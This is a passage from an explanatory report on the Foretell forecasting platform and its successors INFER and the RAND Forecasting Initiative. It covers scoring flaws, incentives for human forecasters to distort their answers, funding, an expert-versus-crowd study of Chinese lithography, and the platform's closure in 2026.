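The Pro Forecasters were 50 people whom CSET had picked for their accuracy over the previous year. Samotsvety's score was about 12 times theirs in 2021, and nearly 15 times the runner-up's in 2020. These ratios do not show that the team was 12 or 15 times more accurate.

These are sums of relative Brier scores, so they show distance from the median forecaster. Suppose two teams stay active throughout the same 20 questions, on which the median forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.30. One team averages 0.25 and the other 0.295:

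first team: 20 × (0.25 − 0.30) = −1.0

second team: 20 × (0.295 − 0.30) = −0.1

The first team's total is ten times the second's, although its error is only about 15 percent smaller. The ratio is so large because the second team is close to the median, which puts its total near zero.

A team's total also depends on how many questions it answers. A third team that averages 0.20 on five such questions finishes on −0.5, half the first team's total, despite being the most accurate of the three. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters tend to score −0.05 or lower on a question. At −0.05 per question, Samotsvety's total of −3.259 would take about 65 questions, and the Pro Forecasters' −0.267 about five. Much of Samotsvety's lead over them may therefore come from answering more questions.

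Competition among teams in 2020 also seems to have been weak. Molly Hickman, whom Samotsvety now lists as a member, finished eighth among individuals that season with a score of −0.529, far better than the second-best team's.

Raw Brier scores give a better idea of how good the three were. On Good Judgment Open, Yagudin scored 0.185 against a median of 0.275, Sempere 0.206 against 0.290, and Lifland 0.230 against 0.301. Their scores were 24 to 33 percent lower than the median, a substantial advantage, on questions they had chosen themselves. In September 2022, Samotsvety's members held the top four places in the platform's all-time ranking.

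### What the rankings rewarded

Sempere, one of the winners, was also a leading critic of the competition. His *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (2020) describes several ways such platforms reward the wrong behaviour. He and Alex Lawsen expanded the argument in their 2021 paper and added the proof about questions that close early. Their other criticisms concern what forecasters do to finish near the top.

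A prize for the best few forecasters encourages gambling, because a forecaster gains little by giving the same sensible answer as everyone else. She may do better by betting on a surprise, since she will stand out if it happens and lose little if it does not. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a tournament of five questions in which one player knew the true probabilities and 30 others made errors. When the player who knew the probabilities reported them honestly, she reached the top three 13.5 percent of the time, not much better than the 10 percent expected by chance. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2 percent, and distorting two raised it to 17.3 percent.

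These simulations used the scoring rule of Metaculus, another forecasting site, and the benefit of distorting a single answer shrank considerably after about ten questions. But Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, later disproved the common belief that contestants become truthful as the number of events grows. Foretell also used a cut-off to select its Pro Forecasters.

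Ranking forecasters against each other also discourages them from sharing what they know, because posting a useful fact helps their rivals catch up. On Metaculus, eight of the ten leading forecasters commented on at most 16 percent of the questions they answered, and one of the ten admitted to commenting less because it was better not to share. This mattered to Foretell because CSET used forecasters' written reasons in its reports, for instance to explain that many thought the Beijing Olympics made a Chinese attack less likely.

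Questions about unlikely disasters also have a problem, which is that they barely reward a forecaster for being more accurate than the crowd. One example, from the discussion below Sempere's original post, was whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail in 2020. If the crowd says 3 percent and a forecaster correctly says 0, she gains only 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018, compared with the 0.05 that a good forecaster can expect elsewhere. Yet the difference between 0 and 3 percent would matter a great deal to anyone living below the dam. CSET's questions about war with China had the same problem.

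A Cultivate Labs developer, posting as BenRoesch, replied to the 2020 version. He argued that relative scores encourage people to forecast where they can improve on the crowd, "which is exactly what we want", and that even if forecasters wrote misleading reasons, everyone could still see their probabilities. He agreed that prizes were a problem and said that Cultivate Labs had tried awarding them by lottery, with better odds for better forecasters, which seemed to help somewhat. His main point was that getting people to forecast at all had been "a much, much bigger problem" than which questions they picked.

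That is a fair defence for a small platform such as Foretell, where some metrics in the December study had fewer than 70 forecasts, but it does not address the later proof. Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, responded to the proof by telling Sempere and Lawsen that it had known about the flaw and had raised it during IARPA's tournament, but that other participants had voted against correcting it. The company's professional superforecasters used a separate platform with a proper scoring rule.

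The correction itself is simple. The software should divide by the number of days for which a question was scheduled, even if it closes sooner. In the earlier example of an event with a 10 percent chance of happening within the first two weeks of a year-long question, the expected penalty becomes

0.1 × (2/52) × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is smallest when p is 0.10, the forecaster's true belief. The drawback is that questions that close early are worth fewer points. Metaculus already scored questions this way, and new users asked about it so often that the site added an explanation to its help page.

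## From Maryland to RAND to closure (2022 to 2026)

By the time CSET published its study of the Pentagon and Silicon Valley in December 2021, Foretell's successor already had its money. Open Philanthropy had recommended $7,993,780 over two years for the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), a research centre at the University of Maryland that the US government funds. The grant was for two forecasting platforms, and Adam Russell, ARLIS's chief scientist, led the project. The award dates from September 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security*, a month after Open Philanthropy had renewed its support for CSET. (Good Ventures is the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants.)

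### Letting officials set the questions

On 31 January 2022, Russell (2022) told Foretell's users in *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* that US policymakers would now define the questions, and that the results would "directly support future policy guidance and resource decisions". Officials who had asked a question would at least have a reason to look at the answer, whereas CSET could previously only hope that they would read Foretell's results. Russell did not mention scenarios or trend departure.

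He also promised to expand the Pro Forecaster programme, train more people and hold events about how the forecasts were informing policy. The first topics would be American competitiveness in AI, advanced computing and biotechnology, along with the effects of climate change.

After the move, Cultivate Labs still ran the software, and Foretell's forecasters, who numbered more than 2,000 according to Russell, kept their accounts. INFER's staff also resolved questions inherited from Foretell. For example, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What percentage of the combined revenue of the top five semiconductor manufacturing* (2020) opened in December 2020 and resolved in May 2022, after 63 people had made 84 forecasts.

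Maryland Today's *Project Seeks the Wisdom—and Foresight—of the Crowd* gives three examples of INFER's early questions:

- How much will a ton of aluminium cost on 1 June?
- Will Republika Srpska, the Serb-run part of Bosnia, secede by next April?
- Which semiconductor company will have the highest revenue this year?

Just over half of the 82 forecasts on aluminium were for a price between $3,000 and $3,500, and 94 percent of those on Bosnia were for no secession. Pro Forecasters could earn a few hundred dollars a month. One of them, Nicole Catanzarite, had a doctorate in neuroscience and cognitive science and no background in public policy.

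Russell also wanted to research how to get useful answers from people with little training in a subject, and how far ahead they could forecast.

### Who used the forecasts

Adam Siegel, chief executive of Cultivate Labs, told Maryland Today that the government recipients varied and that every question was a high priority "for someone, somewhere". INFER listed the intelligence agencies, the Department of Defense and the Department of State among the organisations it supported. But no agency seems to have said publicly that it used a particular forecast, and no published account links an INFER forecast to a decision.

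Intelligence agencies rarely explain how they reach their conclusions, so their silence is weak evidence that nobody used the forecasts. But the questions were public, so an agency could have confirmed that it had asked one without revealing what it did with the answer.

There is also no public evidence that a classified site ever opened. Such a site would have let analysts forecast with secret information and ask questions they could not ask in public. Russell had described the public site as one of several the programme would operate. In February 2024, more than two years after the award, RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) announced INFER's change of name and described classified sites only as a future goal. It is therefore unclear whether ARLIS built the second platform included in Open Philanthropy's grant.

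### The move to RAND

RAND took over the programme from ARLIS in February 2024, with Cultivate Labs as its partner, and relaunched it that September as the RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI), the last successor to Foretell. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had previously led IARPA, which sponsored the original forecasting tournament, and CSET, which launched Foretell.

In August 2024 Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $3.4 million over two years to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he put it towards a forecasting platform for professional forecasters and RAND staff, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*. The grant description does not name RFI, but the money was very probably for RFI, which launched the next month, had a team of Pro Forecasters and had just started to include RAND staff.

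Open Philanthropy had explained its confidence in Matheny when it made a separate $2.5 million gift, also to be spent at his discretion, for technology policy training and a research fund. It was impressed by his work at IARPA, at CSET and in the White House, and thought RAND was well placed to use the money. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance grantmaking, recommended that gift and had also investigated the ARLIS grant. Benjamin Tereick, of its forecasting team, recommended the $3.4 million.

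Backing someone with this record was reasonable, especially for a project that needed access to officials. The drawback was that the programme could change owners without anyone having to convince a new funder. Government agencies were the platform's intended customers, but there is no public record of one paying for it.

### RFI's first year

In 2024 the platform received 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions from people in 66 countries, according to *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024). Some questions came from RAND researchers. One team wanted to know how Russian propaganda might affect Germany's 2025 elections, and another was studying security and democratic government in Africa.

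A "U.S. government stakeholder" that RFI did not name asked about economic crises in South America and Africa, hostile action in the South China Sea, China's AI technology and the conflict in Syria. The aim was to make officials more aware of unlikely events with severe effects. Relative scoring gave forecasters little reward for improving on the crowd on these questions, as with the question about the Three Gorges Dam.

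The RAND Forecasting Initiative (RFI) covered a wider range of subjects than Foretell had, grouping its questions under Iran, the war in Ukraine and international diplomacy, as well as science and AI. RAND (2025) described RFI as a "methods center" in its Global and Emerging Risks division, which meant that RFI now served other RAND researchers as well as officials. RFI also hired six Pro Forecasters to mentor RAND's analysts and help them use forecasts in their research. This was a practical response to the problem of unread forecasts, because the forecasters worked directly with the people writing the reports.

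Lennart Heim started on Foretell, where he met with a group every two weeks to work on forecasts, and became a Pro Forecaster. Like the platform, he moved to RAND, where he worked on the computing power behind AI from January 2024 to December 2025. In RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*, he recalls being in a group that correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He doesn't give the forecast's date or probability, and both matter, because a forecast of 60 percent in October 2021 would have been far more useful than one of 95 percent the day before the invasion.

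### Did the Pro Forecasters beat the crowd?

RFI reported that its 50 Pro Forecasters consistently outperformed the crowd in 2024. It cited a chart of their cumulative relative Brier score, which fell as questions resolved over the season, meaning that the Pros were beating the median forecaster. The claim is easy to believe because RFI had picked them for their accuracy, assigned them topics each month and arranged meetings with experts.

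But an official would see the crowd forecast, which is usually harder to beat than the median forecaster. If a large crowd were split evenly between the 40 and 80 percent forecasts in the earlier example, the median score would still be 0.40 and the crowd forecast would still score 0.32. A Pro who said 58 percent would score 0.35, beating the median forecaster but losing to the crowd forecast.

RFI could have compared the Pros' combined forecast with everyone else's on the same questions and days. A government customer could then have judged whether the 50 Pros were worth paying for when the rest of the crowd forecast for free.

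### Experts against the crowd on Chinese lithography

In 2020 CSET promised to compare Foretell's crowd with subject experts. RAND eventually made that comparison on the question of whether China could build its own lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. American export controls are meant to keep the best of these machines out of China. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older type. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them commercially.

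Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, worked with RFI on two questions, described in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's Lithography Leap*. The crowd could forecast from 22 October to 30 November 2024. The final forecasts come from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024):

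| Chinese machine | Required speed | Deadline | Crowd's chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 140 wafers an hour | Before 1 January 2026 | 37% |
| EUV | 90 wafers an hour | Before 1 January 2030 | 45% |

The required speeds were about half those of ASML's latest models, and prototypes did not count.

RAND used the Delphi method for the other half of the study. In this method, experts usually give estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* assesses both approaches. According to ThinkTankWeekly (2026), which summarises think-tank reports, the two groups identified similar influences on China's progress, and the Delphi group was slightly more accurate. Russell had told Maryland Today in INFER's first year that expertise "is not a good predictor of being right", so this result went mildly against the programme's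 premise.

The evidence is very limited, though, because only the DUV deadline had passed when the report came out in May 2026. If no Chinese machine met the criteria, the more accurate group on that question was the one that gave the lower probability. The crowd's 37 percent would then have a Brier score of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an expert forecast of 30 percent, for instance, would have a better score of 0.09. One event cannot show that experts are generally better at such forecasts, particularly when the gap is small.

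The answer to the DUV question was almost certainly no. In June 2026, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* identified a prototype from Yuliangsheng as China's most advanced immersion machine. Two months later, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put China's DUV production target at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and reported that China's EUV prototype had not produced any chips.

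The crowd's 45 percent for EUV looks high next to the AI Futures Project's estimate, which was based on ASML's history. The global industry began commercial EUV development in 1997 and was making advanced chips with the machines in 2020, 23 years later. China's effort began somewhere between 2015 and 2021, so at the same pace it would reach that stage between 2038 and 2044. The project also compared China's 2025 prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008. ASML's customers took another 12 to 14 years to reach commercial production, so China would get there between 2037 and 2039.

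But the AI Futures Project was forecasting large-scale chip production, while RFI asked only about a machine capable of 90 wafers an hour. That difference could shift the date by years, since ASML's own EUV machines spent about 13 years in what could be called a pre-commercial stage. This is why the project called RFI's forecasts useful but sensitive to wording. The project's own method relies on ASML's experience alone, and China can skip some of ASML's mistakes, such as trying liquid xenon in the light source before switching to tin. China has also hired former ASML employees and salvaged parts from older machines.

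RFI did not score either question, because Dang was interested in a longer period than the programme wanted to wait. Forecasters therefore had less reason to work hard on them, which may have put the crowd at a disadvantage. Dang also wanted the reasons behind the forecasts, and the two groups did about equally well at providing them, if ThinkTankWeekly's summary is right.

### The end of the platform

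By August 2026 RFI had closed. The RAND Forecasting Initiative site is now a permanent read-only archive with these totals for Foretell, INFER and RFI together:

| Record | Total |
|---|---|
| Forecasters | 3,433 |
| Forecasts | 200,901 |
| Written rationales | 183,752 |
| Questions published | 409 |
| Questions scored | 298 |
| Seasons | 7 |

More than a quarter of the questions never produced a score. Some, like the two on lithography, were never meant to be scored, and the data for others became unavailable. The crowd also grew much more slowly after Foretell. Russell counted more than 2,000 forecasters in January 2022, so if RAND counted in the same way, INFER and RFI added fewer than 1,500 in over four years.

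RAND has not published a closing date or a reason. It was still interested in the subject in May 2026, when it published *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, by Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro. They recommend using forecasts to support, not replace, the methods that intelligence analysts already use, including scenario planning. Page had reached much the same view at CSET in 2021.

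The funding had also become less certain. Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. It still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. The two years covered by the gift to RAND were due to end in about August 2026. Neither organisation has publicly said that RFI closed because of money.

### The argument over funding forecasting

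*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacked the whole field. It estimated that effective altruists, who try to give money where it does the most good, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Its writer was a successful forecaster who had once ranked first on Manifold, a prediction site, and had made money on another.

The writer mainly argues that donors began with a tool they liked and then looked for problems it could solve. The writer accepts that funding a few long shots made sense, but says donors should stop when the large benefits do not appear. Other causes had achieved results such as freeing hens from cages and saving about 200,000 lives from malaria, while forecasting had no comparable list of better decisions. The writer also argues that if forecasts were valuable, more of the money would go to teams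 answering important questions and less to new platforms.

Some of these doubts were older. A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program forecasting* questioned whether forecasting sites were worth their users' time and admitted having been "somewhat addicted" to one.

Coefficient Giving argues for forecasting on the grounds that officials in national security and public health often rely on intuition and vague language. One person's "probably" may mean 60 percent and another's 90 percent. If they use numbers, they can see where they disagree and later check whose judgment deserved trust. Coefficient Giving's own staff make numerical forecasts about their grants. The argument is a good reason to expect forecasts to help, but it does not address the post's complaint that nobody could show that they had.

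The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, tried to answer it in the comments. He declared his interest and said that the institute's research had informed important decisions, but that much of the evidence was confidential and had been seen mainly by its funders. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks, whose influence is also hard to measure, and was still uncertain whether forecasting research would have enough impact. Another commenter, from a platform for social science predictions, knew of governments and organisations with combined budgets above $100 billion that were interested in forecasts, but she expected the vast majority to do nothing substantive with them.

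Confidentiality is a better excuse for INFER than for most forecasting projects, because intelligence agencies were among its intended users. The comparison with think tanks also favors it. The ARLIS grant and the gift to RAND total $11.4 million, about a ninth of what Open Philanthropy gave CSET. That is roughly $38,000 for each of the 298 scored questions, a crude figure because it leaves out Foretell's costs and includes whatever ARLIS spent on a second platform. At that price, an answer would still be well worth buying if it improved a decision on export controls, but not if no official read it.

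An agency could show which of these was more common without revealing secrets. If it paid for a second year of questions from its own budget, it presumably found the first year useful. Neither ARLIS nor RAND seems to have named an agency that paid for a second year this way.
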